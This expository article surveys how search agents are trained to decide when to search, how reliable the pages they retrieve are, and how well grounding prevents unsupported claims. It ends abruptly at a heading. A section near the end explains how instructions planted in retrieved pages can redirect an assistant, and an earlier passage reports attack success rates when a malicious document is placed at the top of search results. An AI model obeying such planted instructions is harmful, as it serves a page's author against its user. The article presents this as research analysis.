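Most recent search agents learn when to search through *reinforcement learning*. The model tries a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Search-R1, which Jin, Zeng and colleagues published in 2025, is the standard example. Its prompt allows the model to search if it finds it lacks some knowledge. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

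A common training method called GRPO compares the attempts at one question with each other. In its standard form, each attempt *i* gets an *advantage*

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

where *r* is the reward and sd is the standard deviation within the group. Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of attempts with a negative one.

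Suppose that during training a model makes five attempts to name the capital of Peru, and searches in three of them. All five answers are right and earn a reward of 1. No attempt scores above the average, so training doesn't discourage the three pointless searches.

Now suppose the question is about an obscure bridge. Two of the three attempts with a search are right, and both attempts from memory are wrong. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.22, and each wrong one gets about −0.82. The advantages total about +1.63 for the attempts with a search and −1.63 for those from memory.

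Over thousands of questions, training pushes the model towards searching on the obscure ones and only slightly on the familiar ones. The same weights handle both, so the habit of searching spreads from obscure questions to familiar ones. Misleading documents push somewhat against searching, but on the usual test questions search helps far more often than it hurts. The reward counts only the benefit of a right answer and sets every other term in the decision rule to zero, so even a tiny chance that searching helps is enough to favour it.

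Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) confirmed the result in *AdaSearch* by testing a published Search-R1 model with 7 billion parameters. The model searched on every question, so the conditional instruction in the prompt had no visible effect by then. It could have answered 27.6% of the questions from memory. Searching did make it more accurate, as it got 39.4% right, nearly 12 points more than a model trained the same way without search.

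Constant searching here means at least one search per question, not an endless series. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on the Search-R1 reward. On questions that often needed several facts, the model averaged 1.7 searches, out of a maximum of four. This simple reward also gave the highest average accuracy in three of their five comparisons with rewards that score individual steps.

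A reward for correct answers also doesn't depend on where the answers came from. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on 9,000 questions and found that the document collection lacked the evidence for 3,321 of them. The model still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once. It got 831 right in every attempt, so there was no difference between attempts to learn from. It got the other 866 right in some attempts and wrong in others, so training rewarded the attempts that happened to be right, probably in many cases by guessing. When the researchers added the missing documents and trained again, accuracy rose by 2 to 6 points, more than the difference between training methods.

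### Avoidable searches and missed ones

An agent that searches on every question can still miss searches it needs. For example, if a user asks how old a film's director was when the film came out, the agent might search for the director's name, which it could have given correctly without searching, and then guess the director's year of birth.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues measured how often two 7-billion-parameter agents, Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, searched unnecessarily. For each step where an agent had searched, they asked it to answer that step's question using only its memory and what it had already found. Search-R1 could do this in 27.7% of its search steps and R1-Searcher in 20.2%. The share of avoidable searches was substantial whether the agent had solved the problem in one search or several.

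Wu, Zhang and colleagues then checked the steps in which the agents had not searched, and found errors in 34% of Search-R1's and 63% of R1-Searcher's. They treat these figures as rates of under-searching, which probably overstates the problem. A model can make an error because it reasoned badly from facts it already had, and another search wouldn't necessarily have helped.

Their remedy, β-GRPO, makes the training reward depend on the model's confidence. An attempt earns a reward of 1 only if its answer is right and, if it searched, every token in its queries had a probability above a threshold, which they set at 0.4. They started from an existing Search-R1 model with 3 billion parameters because a model trained with β-GRPO from the beginning didn't learn to search effectively.

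Average accuracy over seven sets of questions was 34.4%, compared with 30.9% for the same model after further training with the ordinary reward. By the paper's measure, missed searches fell from 42.0% to 34.7% of the steps without a search, while avoidable searches fell only from 21.1% to 19.9% of the steps with one. This fits the training signal, because rewarding confident queries makes searches better and perhaps more frequent where they help, but gives the model little reason to skip unnecessary ones.

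### Why a flat charge produces too few searches

The obvious correction is to charge for each search. Lin and colleagues tested this with the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.05\,n & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

where *n* is the number of searches. A charge of 0.05 looks harmless. If a search raises the chance of a right answer from 20% to 60%, the average reward still rises from 0.20 to 0.57, so a model that maximised its average reward would search.

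During training, the two answers from memory in the five attempts at the capital of Peru now earn 1, and the three with a search earn 0.95. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies this small difference, giving advantages of +1.22 and −0.82. Right and wrong answers about the bridge get the same values, so training discourages a needless search on a familiar question as strongly as it discourages a wrong answer about the bridge.

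On a very hard question, all five attempts may fail whether or not the model searches. They all score 0, so the model learns nothing about the need to look further. Meanwhile, it keeps learning from familiar questions not to search, and it starts answering other questions from memory too.

This account follows from the arithmetic of the method, but Lin and colleagues didn't test it directly. Their own explanation is that the penalty treats necessary and redundant searches alike, so a model can avoid it by skipping both. Still, when they made the penalty five times as large, searches fell only from 0.77 to 0.67 per question, as one would expect if the stretching hides most of the penalty's size.

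### AdaSearch: judging memory first

Lin and colleagues' alternative separates two skills that the other rewards mix together, answering a question and deciding how to answer it.

In the first stage of training, the model practises answering under two prompts, one that tells it to use only its own knowledge and one that lets it search. A right answer gets a reward of 1. GRPO compares each attempt only with others made under the same prompt, so neither approach can displace the other.

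In the second stage, the model learns to judge whether it can answer a question from memory. It first answers each training question from memory several times. If at least half of the answers are right, the question gets the label "yes", meaning that memory suffices. Otherwise it gets "no". The model then sees the question again, reasons about whether it can answer from memory, and writes "yes" or "no". It earns a reward of 1 if this matches the label.

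When a user asks a question, the trained model first judges whether it can answer from memory. A "yes" leads to the memory prompt and a "no" to the search prompt. The typical mistake is now to misjudge what the model can answer from memory, and a person can see the mistake in the written reasoning.

Lin and colleagues compared the methods on seven sets of factual questions, with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia as the collection and at most three searches per question. These are the averages for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters:

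| Training reward | Right answers | Searches per question | Known questions answered without a search | Skipped searches where memory was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only (Search-R1) | 38.1% | 1.64 | 0% | hardly any skipped |
| Flat charge of 0.05 | 33.2% | 0.77 | 76.8% | 36.1% |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 1.08 | 68.8% | 45.1% |

AdaSearch used 34% fewer searches than Search-R1, and its accuracy was 2.1 points lower. The flat penalty reduced searches further, but accuracy was 4.9 points lower than Search-R1's. The pattern was similar with a Llama model of the same size, where accuracy was 40.7% for Search-R1, 39.0% for AdaSearch and 36.2% for the flat penalty.

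Lin and colleagues' preferred measure is an F1 score, which combines the last two columns of the table:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Recall is the share of known questions that the model answered without a search. Precision is the share of skipped searches where the model's memory was right. On the score that combines the two, AdaSearch got 54.0, the flat penalty 47.3 and Search-R1 0.1. This score understates Search-R1's performance because it gives no credit for searching when a search is needed, so a model that always searches scores zero. A more balanced measure averages the share of correct decisions on known questions and the share on unknown ones. On that measure, Search-R1 scores 50.0%, the flat penalty 69.7% and AdaSearch 76.3%.

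The last column of the table shows that when AdaSearch chose not to search, its answer from memory was wrong more than half the time. Some of this may come from the scoring. The training labels accepted any answer that contained the reference answer, while the test required an exact match, so the model probably learned to skip the search on some questions where the test then marked its answer wrong. But a 3-billion-parameter model also stores fairly few facts. Lin and colleagues trained no model larger than 7 billion parameters, and how well the method works on the much larger models in commercial assistants is an open question.

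Two larger models checked the agents' reasoning for an explicit judgement of what the agents knew, and found one in 44% and 48% of AdaSearch's responses to a sample of 500 questions and in about 7% of Search-R1's. Lin and colleagues also trained a version to output "yes" or "no" without reasoning first. On the Qwen model its F1 score was 51.1 and its accuracy 37.0%, a point higher than with reasoning. On the Llama model both were lower than with reasoning. Most of the improvement over Search-R1 therefore comes from teaching the decision separately, and a smaller part comes from reasoning.

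### Comparing the same question with and without search

Knowing whether memory suffices is only half of the decision. The other half is whether a search would do better. Suppose that every response is either right or wrong and that harm plays no part. The decision rule from the previous section then says to search when

$$p_{\text{search}} - p_{\text{memory}} > \frac{C}{B + L}$$

where *B* is the benefit of a right answer, *L* the loss from a wrong one and *C* the cost of the search. With a benefit and a loss of 10 and a cost of 1, a search has to raise the chance of a right answer by more than 5 points. AdaSearch looks only at the chance from memory. If memory is right 40% of the time and a search only 30%, because the available pages are poor, AdaSearch will still search.

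In *When Should LLMs Search?*, a paper accepted at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, Kim (2026) builds the comparison into training. The model answers each question twice, once without search and once with a required search, and a judge marks both responses. The standard for success depends on the task, so asking for clarification can be the right response to an ambiguous question. The two runs have four possible outcomes. The labels below follow from Kim's definition that a search is needed only if it improves on the run without one. The first and last examples are invented.

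| Without search | With search | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No search | The capital of Peru |
| Right | Wrong | No search | The capital of Georgia: the model asks which Georgia, but with search it answers "Tbilisi" |
| Wrong | Right | Search | The occupation of Lothrop Stoddard, a writer and journalist |
| Wrong | Wrong | Unsolved | The height of a village church that no page gives |

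In a third run, the model chooses freely whether to search, and its choice can be compared with the label. Kim first trains the model to imitate the labelled choices. Kim then applies *preference optimisation*, which shows the model a better and a worse choice for the same question and makes the better one more likely.

Kim reports that two small models became better at deciding whether to search. On questions where the paired runs had produced a usable label, macro-F1 rose from 0.708 to 0.824 for Gemma E2B and from 0.705 to 0.837 for Qwen3.5-4B. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes, so a model can't do well by favouring one of them. Gemma mainly learned to leave out needless searches, while Qwen also made more of the searches it had been missing. A general instruction to search more, or to search less, could not have made both corrections.

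The method's labels depend partly on chance in individual runs. If a model guesses the right answer once without search, the method labels the question "no search" even though the model doesn't know the answer. The comparison by Wu and colleagues in *To Call or Not to Call* has the same weakness. Repeating each run would reduce the noise but multiply the compute needed. The labels are also specific to one model and one search tool, so they may not hold if an operator replaces either.

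The paired runs are possible only in training, where someone knows the right answer. With a real user, the model has to predict the outcome from the question alone.

### Deciding when to stop

After the first search, an agent has to decide whether to answer, open one of the pages it found, or send another query. Zhang and colleagues found that each further round helped less, especially after the third. They tested Search-R1 and an agent built on GPT-4o on HotpotQA, whose questions each need facts from more than one document.

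Their training method, DAS, applies a comparison like Kim's to every step. After an agent finishes a question, the software returns to each point where the agent searched and makes it answer immediately instead. If that answer is right, the search was unnecessary. If the agent's final answer was wrong, the software counts this as stopping too early and makes the agent continue searching to produce a better run.

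Each error yields a pair of runs, a preferred one, *c*, and a rejected one, *r*. Training then reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(k\left[\log\frac{\pi(c)}{\pi_0(c)} - \log\frac{\pi(r)}{\pi_0(r)}\right]\right)$$

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a run, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *k* sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the preferred run becomes more likely and the rejected run less likely, relative to the original model.

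Zhang and colleagues report fewer errors of both kinds, along with better accuracy and efficiency. Their assumption that a wrong answer always means too little information is doubtful, because the agent may have had the right document and misread it, as one of Pandey's small models did with the composer of *The Phantom of the Opera*. Training on this assumption would also teach the agent to keep searching when a question has no answer. Their tests would not have revealed this problem because they used only questions with known answers.

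Counterfactual pairs can also teach stopping more directly. *CaRT* (2025) trains models on pairs of nearly identical histories, in which a small change determines whether stopping is the right choice. The model can't rely on the length of the history, so it has to learn which piece of information makes the difference.

Another approach leaves the stopping decision to a separate controller that runs while the agent works. In *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, Fang and colleagues (2026) give the agent fixed limits on tool calls and tokens. The controller estimates the *value of information* of each possible action, or how much it is expected to help with the task, and uses these estimates to allocate the remaining budget. It also decides when the evidence is good enough to commit to an answer. Such a controller can keep the agent within these limits, but its decisions depend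 on the accuracy of its estimates, and an agent that overrates its evidence will still stop too soon.

Rewarding each search for the information it brings can also lower accuracy. One method that Zhao and colleagues tested, IGPO, scores a search by how much it raises the probability the model assigns to the right answer. With IGPO, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged three searches, against 1.7 with the answer-only reward, and was slightly less accurate. On a weaker model, accuracy was far lower, at 29.7% against 45.5%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the weaker model's probabilities being too noisy to show which searches had helped.

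### What the rewards leave out

Nearly all of these methods reward correct answers, and some also reward using fewer searches. The training questions come mostly from collections of factual questions with short reference answers, so the training provides little guidance for other kinds of requests.

AdaSearch lets the model choose only between memory and search, so it can't abstain or ask what the user means. When Lin and colleagues tested it on questions that nobody can answer, it chose to search every time. They count this as a perfect score because the model can't answer those questions from memory. OverSearchQA rewards declining such questions, so by its standard each of those searches would be over-searching. Kim's comparison handles this better because it can favor asking for clarification over searching.

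These rewards also leave out harm. If a man asks for the home address of a nurse he has been threatening, a model that searches whenever it lacks the answer will search for the address, and the rewards won't penalize it for the harm that could follow. SafeSearch, a training method that adds safety to the reward, is an exception.

Searching less lowers the risk from bad pages. Lin and colleagues used a set of attacks by Dong and colleagues (2026) and placed a malicious document at the top of the first search's results. Search-R1 searched on 97% of the questions, and the attack succeeded on 91.7%. AdaSearch searched on 80%, and the attack succeeded on 76.7%. If the attack worked only when the model searched, it succeeded in about 95% of Search-R1's searches and 96% of AdaSearch's. AdaSearch's whole advantage therefore came from searching less often, since it was no better at resisting a malicious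 document once it had retrieved one.

The rewards also don't depend on how the person will use the answer. A student who needs a page to cite in an essay can't use a correct date without a source, but these methods would count the search that found the page as wasted. Someone settling a bet over dinner may prefer a quick answer from memory. A person asking about the dose of a medicine has far more to lose from an error than either of them.

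AdaSearch has a setting that could reflect some of these differences, the share of answers from memory that must be right for the model to skip a search. Raising this threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased accuracy from 36.0% to 36.8% and searches from 1.08 to 1.21 per question. When the model skipped a search, its answer from memory was right 55.9% of the time, up from 45.1%. A higher threshold would suit the question about medicine, and a lower one would suit the bet, but Lin and colleagues fix the threshold during training, so the model uses the same one for everyone.

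## What kinds of pages a search brings back

Once an assistant searches, its answer depends heavily on a handful of pages that the user didn't choose. Some are reliable, but others are out of date or wrong, and a few were written mainly to mislead.

### How a search selects pages

The assistant first turns the question into one or more queries. Google's Gemini uses a technique called *fan-out*, which splits a question into smaller searches and combines the results. Popular Science gives the example of a request for cheap attractions in Chicago for elderly tourists. Gemini might run one search for attractions, another for ticket prices and a third for step-free access.

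A search system then ranks pages by how well they match each query. According to Popular Science, a site's prominence in Google or Bing has some effect on its rank, but a little-known site can rank higher if its text is more relevant. The model receives text from only the top few results, so the rest don't affect the answer. AI companies don't publish the full details of this process.

A page can be highly relevant to a query and still be false. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery. Russia had shelled it, and Kremlin-aligned outlets had blamed Ukraine. A query that keeps the user's wording may match the accusation better than the correction. If a propaganda network has posted the story on several sites, the top results may all be copies that look to the model like independent reports.

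The model can still catch the problem when it reads the results. All the chatbots in NPR's test pointed out that the monastery question had a false premise. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. In its published rules, OpenAI tells its models to focus on evidence from reliable sources, but a model can't use a reliable page that the search didn't return.

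### Where good coverage is thin

Even a crude ranking will probably return some reliable outlets when many of them have covered a subject. The risk of unreliable results is greater when few have. NPR cites a working paper in which Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

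Breaking news fits that description, because false claims can spread widely before reporters have checked them. So do local stories. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) rated the sources that four assistants cited. For Qwen Chat, Alibaba's assistant, 90.3% of the rated sources were credible on health claims, but only 65.6% were on local claims.

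The language of a search also affects what it brings back. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, tested ten chatbots on news topics in seven languages. In Russian and Chinese, more than half of the responses repeated a false claim or gave no answer. An assistant can sometimes fill such gaps by searching in another language. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that a chatbot had found and summarised for him the only debunking of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish.

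Users can see at once when an ordinary results page has little information, but an assistant is more likely to put together an answer anyway, as the models in OverSearchQA did with unanswerable questions.

### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests chatbots on false claims spreading online. Its prompts imitate an innocent user, a user who already believes the claim, and someone who wants to produce propaganda. In June 2025, NewsGuard (2025) collected 30 responses from each of 11 chatbots.

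The best-known result comes from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), which compared August 2025 with August 2024. The table adds the audit for June 2025, NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) and the January edition of NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The shares of refuted claims for August 2024 and August 2025 are calculated by subtraction.

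| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Refuted the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28.5% | 11.5% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| January 2026 | over 28% | – | – |

Between the two Augusts, as chatbots stopped declining to answer, answers that repeated false claims rose by 17 percentage points and answers that correctly refuted them rose by 14.

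### Whether search caused the rise

According to NewsGuard, chatbots used to decline news questions or point to their training cutoffs, but gaining access to live web search led them to answer everything and treat unreliable sites as credible.

The audit can't establish this, because two things changed at once. In 2024, developers had trained most chatbots to decline most questions about news and politics, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). If a company removed that caution without adding search, false answers would probably still rise.

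In August 2024, chatbots answered 69% of the prompts and gave false answers to 18%, so about 26% of their answers were false. If they had started answering every prompt at that same error rate, about 26% of prompts would have received false answers in August 2025, but the actual figure was 35%. Search may explain the 9-point difference, but the claims may also have been harder, or the questions chatbots used to decline may have been the ones they were most likely to get wrong.

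The choice of claims probably has a large effect on the rate of false answers. That rate rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, almost as much as over the whole year. Chatbots had search well before that summer, so its introduction is unlikely to explain a jump in a single month.

Search alone doesn't explain the results for individual chatbots either. Claude's rate of repeating false claims stayed at 10%, which would be only three responses out of 30. According to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*, Perplexity went from repeating none of the false claims to repeating 46.67%. Perplexity has been a search product since it launched in 2022, so gaining search can't be why it got worse. The pages it retrieved may have got worse, which would support NewsGuard's broader complaint about a polluted web, or the company may have changed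 how its system used them.

A better test gives the same models the same claims with and without search. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) did this with about 6,000 claims. Without outside sources, the models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 on macro-F1, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Built-in web search did not make them reliable, and the key to better performance was high-quality, curated evidence. This suggests the quality of the retrieved pages matters more than whether the model searches at all.

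The audits' 35% figure also doesn't measure how often chatbots are wrong in everyday use, such as when someone asks about train times. NewsGuard tests chatbots on claims that are already misleading people, and some of its prompts ask for propaganda outright. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends this as a deliberate choice because some real users have an agenda, which is a good reason to run the test.

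In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard ran a joint experiment that left out the propaganda requests. They wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each of 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. Six chatbots with web access refuted the narratives about three-quarters of the time. NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, which it counted as failing when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots left a falsehood wholly unchallenged less often than the search engines did.

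The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than both, and Microsoft Bing's failed to refute the narratives most of the time. Google objected that the queries were rare and that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context. NPR's example from Meta AI shows why that defence is weak. The chatbot attributed an invented story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine that had never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

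### When a correction already exists

Publishing an accurate page doesn't ensure that assistants will use it. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in August that several chatbots gave it misinformation about AI-generated images, wars and royal fall-outs, both before and after it published articles on the claims.

Thin coverage may explain errors made before a fact check appears, but not those made afterwards, when at least one good page exists. In those later cases, the assistant may not have searched, the search may have ranked the fact check too low, or the assistant may have read it but relied on another source. The headline finding doesn't separate these causes. Full Fact tends to write about claims that are already confusing people, so its cases are harder than most questions.

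The chatbots look better in Full Fact's separate benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The charity asked several leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, including some on voter ID and support for asylum seekers. None repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. Their more common errors were giving old figures as current and presenting rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A search can cause the second error even when it returns a reliable page, such as official guidance that applies only in England.

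Fact checks may help more in the long run. NPR reports that Wack and other researchers found that such articles can greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data, but this is little help to someone asking about a rumour on the day it spreads.

### What 71.4% reliable means

Popular Science, citing a study it dated to March 2026, reported that GPT-5 quoted reliable sources 71.4% of the time. The same figure appears in the study by Vykopal and colleagues, which first appeared in October 2025.

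They took 100 claims from fact-checking articles, 20 each on health, climate change, the war in Ukraine, US politics and local issues. They put each claim to the assistants in six ways, sometimes as a fact-checker and sometimes as a person who believed the claim. This gave 600 conversations per assistant, all with search on. They then rated the website behind each citation, mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check, a database of ratings for news sites.

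| Assistant | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Sources per conversation | Conversations citing disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 20 | 15% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 6 | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 8 | 4% |

The 28.6% figure for GPT-5 combines the 2.0% of its sources that counted as non-credible with the 26.6% that fell in between, so it should not be read as the share that was unreliable. The study classed social media as mixed and left out sites with no rating. Even a small share of poor sources can affect many conversations when an assistant cites many pages. GPT-5 cited about 20 per conversation, and 15% of its conversations included a disinformation source.

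A study's results can depend heavily on which sites it counts as non-credible. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) used the same database but counted sites of medium credibility as low. If Vykopal and colleagues had done the same, GPT-5's share of non-credible sources might have been closer to 29% than 2%.

Such ratings also leave out most of the web. *The Rise of AI Search* found ratings for only 18.7% of the references in Google's AI Overviews and 20.8% of ordinary search results. A museum's own website may be the best source for its opening hours, but a database of news outlets is unlikely to rate it.

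More importantly, these ratings describe a website's general record. Media Bias/Fact Check's score for factual reporting gives 40% of the weight to failed fact checks, 25% each to sourcing and transparency, and 10% to one-sidedness. The score doesn't show whether a particular article is correct or current, or whether the cited page supports the assistant's sentence. An assistant might also cite a propaganda site to explain that the site's story is false.

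Perplexity had the best source ratings of the four assistants, yet it repeated nearly half of the false claims in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit. The two tests used different claims and prompts, so their results don't contradict each other, but a reader who saw only the source ratings would have expected Perplexity to do much better in the audit.

Vykopal and colleagues also found that 85.8% of the sources GPT-5 cited were credible when it switched to its slower "thinking" mode, compared with 69.8% otherwise. The system switched automatically in only 58 of the 600 conversations. Those may have involved claims with better coverage, so the extra reasoning may not have caused the whole difference.

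### Pages planted to influence assistants

The best-documented campaign is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. NewsGuard says the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, an average of more than 17,000 articles per claim. The American Sunlight Project, which investigated the network, counted 182 domains and subdomains. Mezha's *ChatGPT, Meta AI та інші чат-боти брешуть вдвічі частіше* reports that the investigators took the sites' poor usability as a sign that they were meant for AI systems rather than human readers.

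Some of this material reaches users. In August 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. He hadn't, but six repeated the claim as fact, and The Decoder traces the claim to the Pravda network. Blocking the network's sites doesn't fully solve the problem. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting them directly in March 2025, then began citing the network's posts on the Russian social media platform VK.

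The campaign's overall effect is disputed. NewsGuard describes the network as infecting AI models, and earlier in 2025 it found that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Other results suggest a smaller effect. Vykopal and colleagues found that four assistants cited 28,698 sources across all topics, including about 130 citations of disinformation sources in answers about the war in Ukraine, roughly three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets. NPR found that, in most cases, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at about the same rate as ordinary search results, so assistants may be no more exposed to these sources than search engines are.

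In NPR's test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed responses than in its successful ones. Those sources may have caused the failures. But when few reliable outlets have covered a claim, a search would return more state-aligned sources and the model would also make more errors, even if those sources did not mislead it.

These findings are compatible if planted pages have little effect on most questions and a large effect on a few. A network can't easily outrank the coverage of a major event, but if it invents a quotation from a Moldovan politician, its own sites may for a while be almost the only ones that mention it.

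### Instructions in pages and private details in queries

A retrieved page can also contain instructions meant to change what the assistant does. The model receives the page and the user's request as text in the same input, so it may follow an instruction on the page as if it came from the user. For example, a shop's page could include text telling assistants to recommend its products. The harm can be greater if the assistant can also send messages or open private files. A good source rating offers limited protection, because reputable sites often carry comments and other text that their editors didn't write.

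Searching also sends information out. An outside search company may receive the query, and the owner of any site the assistant opens may learn that someone requested the page. Suppose a tenant asks whether her landlord can evict her for reporting a gas leak, and gives his name and her address. The search needs only the legal question, and a model that writes its own queries can leave out the name and address. GopherCite sent each user's question to Google unchanged, so it would have included both.

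## How far grounding reduces unsupported claims

An assistant can find a good page and still write something the page doesn't support. Grounding is meant to prevent this by supplying facts that the model never learned or learned wrongly, and by giving the reader a link to check.

### From the page to the sentence

If a user asks what a ticket to a small museum costs, a model without search completes "An adult ticket costs €" from its training, which may have taught it little more than what museums usually charge. When the museum's page is in the input, the price on that page becomes the most likely next token, because models learn to reuse names and numbers from earlier in a text.

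Usually nothing forces the model to keep to its sources. GopherCite's software allowed only quotations that matched the page word for word, but an assistant that paraphrases can depart from what the page says in several ways.

When the pages a model retrieves don't contain a fact it needs, the model can supply one from its training. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) describes a parent who asks whether to call a doctor after a child bumps their head. Google's AI Overview, the summary at the top of its search results, told her to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited included that instruction. It is common folk advice, so the model probably learned it in training.

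The model may also misread the page. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports an overview that described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon. According to the cited source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

A model sometimes repeats what it learned in training even when a retrieved page contradicts it. If thousands of training documents give a museum's old ticket price and one retrieved page gives the new price, the model may still write the old one. This looks the same to a reader as a misreading, because in both cases the answer disagrees with the page.

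Finally, the model may apply information from a page to something the page doesn't cover. Another overview in Xu and colleagues' study gave 10:30 p.m. as the approximate end of the 2026 Oscars. One source mentioned that time, but for the 2025 ceremony. Xu and colleagues labelled the claim "vague" and counted it as supported, though a stricter judge might well have rejected it.

In a long conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of its input too. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found in *HalluHard* that 3% to 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer turned up again in later ones.

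### True claims and supported claims

Suppose an assistant makes four claims about the museum and cites pages for three of them:

| Claim | Pages cited | Do the pages support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opens at 10 | Museum's site, tourist office | Both do | Yes |
| An adult ticket costs €12 | Museum's site, travel blog | The site does, but the blog only describes the queues | No, the price went up last week |
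| Under-18s get in free | Museum's site | No, the site offers free entry to under-12s | No |
| Visitors may take photographs | None | – | Yes |

Each of these claims falls into a different combination of true or false and supported or unsupported:

| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Opens at 10 | Photographs allowed |
| **False** | Ticket costs €12 | Under-18s free |

A reader who follows the links will discover the mistake about under-18s, but won't learn that the €12 price is wrong until they reach the ticket desk, because the museum's own site also lists that price.

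Two measures describe how well an answer's citations work. *Citation recall* is the share of claims that their citations fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their claim. The citations fully support two of the four claims here, and three of the five citations do their job:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{2}{4} = 50\% \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{3}{5} = 60\%$$

Precision can rise while recall stays the same or falls. Removing the travel blog raises precision to 75% and leaves recall at 50%. If the assistant cited pages only for the opening time, precision would be 100% and recall 25%. An assistant that cites very little can therefore look careful if only precision is measured.

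Neither measure tests truth. Recall gives credit for the outdated ticket price and none for the correct statement about photographs.

### The same model with and without search

An early comparison, *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021), found that chatbots invented fewer facts when given retrieved text. *Hallucination* is the usual term for a plausible but unfounded statement by a model. Today's models can answer far more without search than those chatbots could, so researchers need harder questions to measure what search still adds.

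Fan and colleagues wrote 950 such questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and computer code. Each question opened a conversation in which another model played the user and asked two follow-up questions. The instructions required the assistant to cite a source for every factual claim.

A judge model, GPT-5-mini, then looked up the sources and read their full text where it could. A claim failed if the source didn't exist, if the assistant had given its details wrongly, or if the source didn't support the claim. For code, the judge checked whether each whole response used packages and functions that exist. Two models took the test with and without search, and these are their failure rates:

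| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, without and with search | GPT-5.2 thinking, without and with search |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Code (whole responses) | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average failure rate and cut GPT's by 29%. Two of the eight scores got worse, Claude's on code and GPT's on legal cases. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, given samples of about 600 responses for code and at most 1,500 claims for law. Many of the legal questions came from bar exams and settled rules, which a model is more likely to know already.

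The gains on research and medicine are large, but they overstate how much more truthful the models became. Without search, a model had to cite sources from memory, and a correct claim failed if the paper cited for it didn't exist. The later questions also differed between the two conditions, because the simulated user wrote each one in response to the conversation so far.

Fan and colleagues measured the two kinds of failure separately for the research questions. With search, Claude's rate of wrong references fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT's from 28.1% to 6.4%. Claims that went beyond their source were harder to remove, falling from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude and only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT. A search can easily confirm that a paper exists, but the details are in the full text, often in a PDF that the model couldn't open from its search results.

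That may also explain the gap between the two models, because GPT cited more research papers and Claude more encyclopedic pages. A paper is often the better authority on its own findings, but a model that has only the abstract tends to make unsupported claims about the rest.

The judge agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, so the exact percentages are uncertain. That much error should not be enough to account for differences as large as those on research and medicine.

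### Scores that look like a before-and-after test

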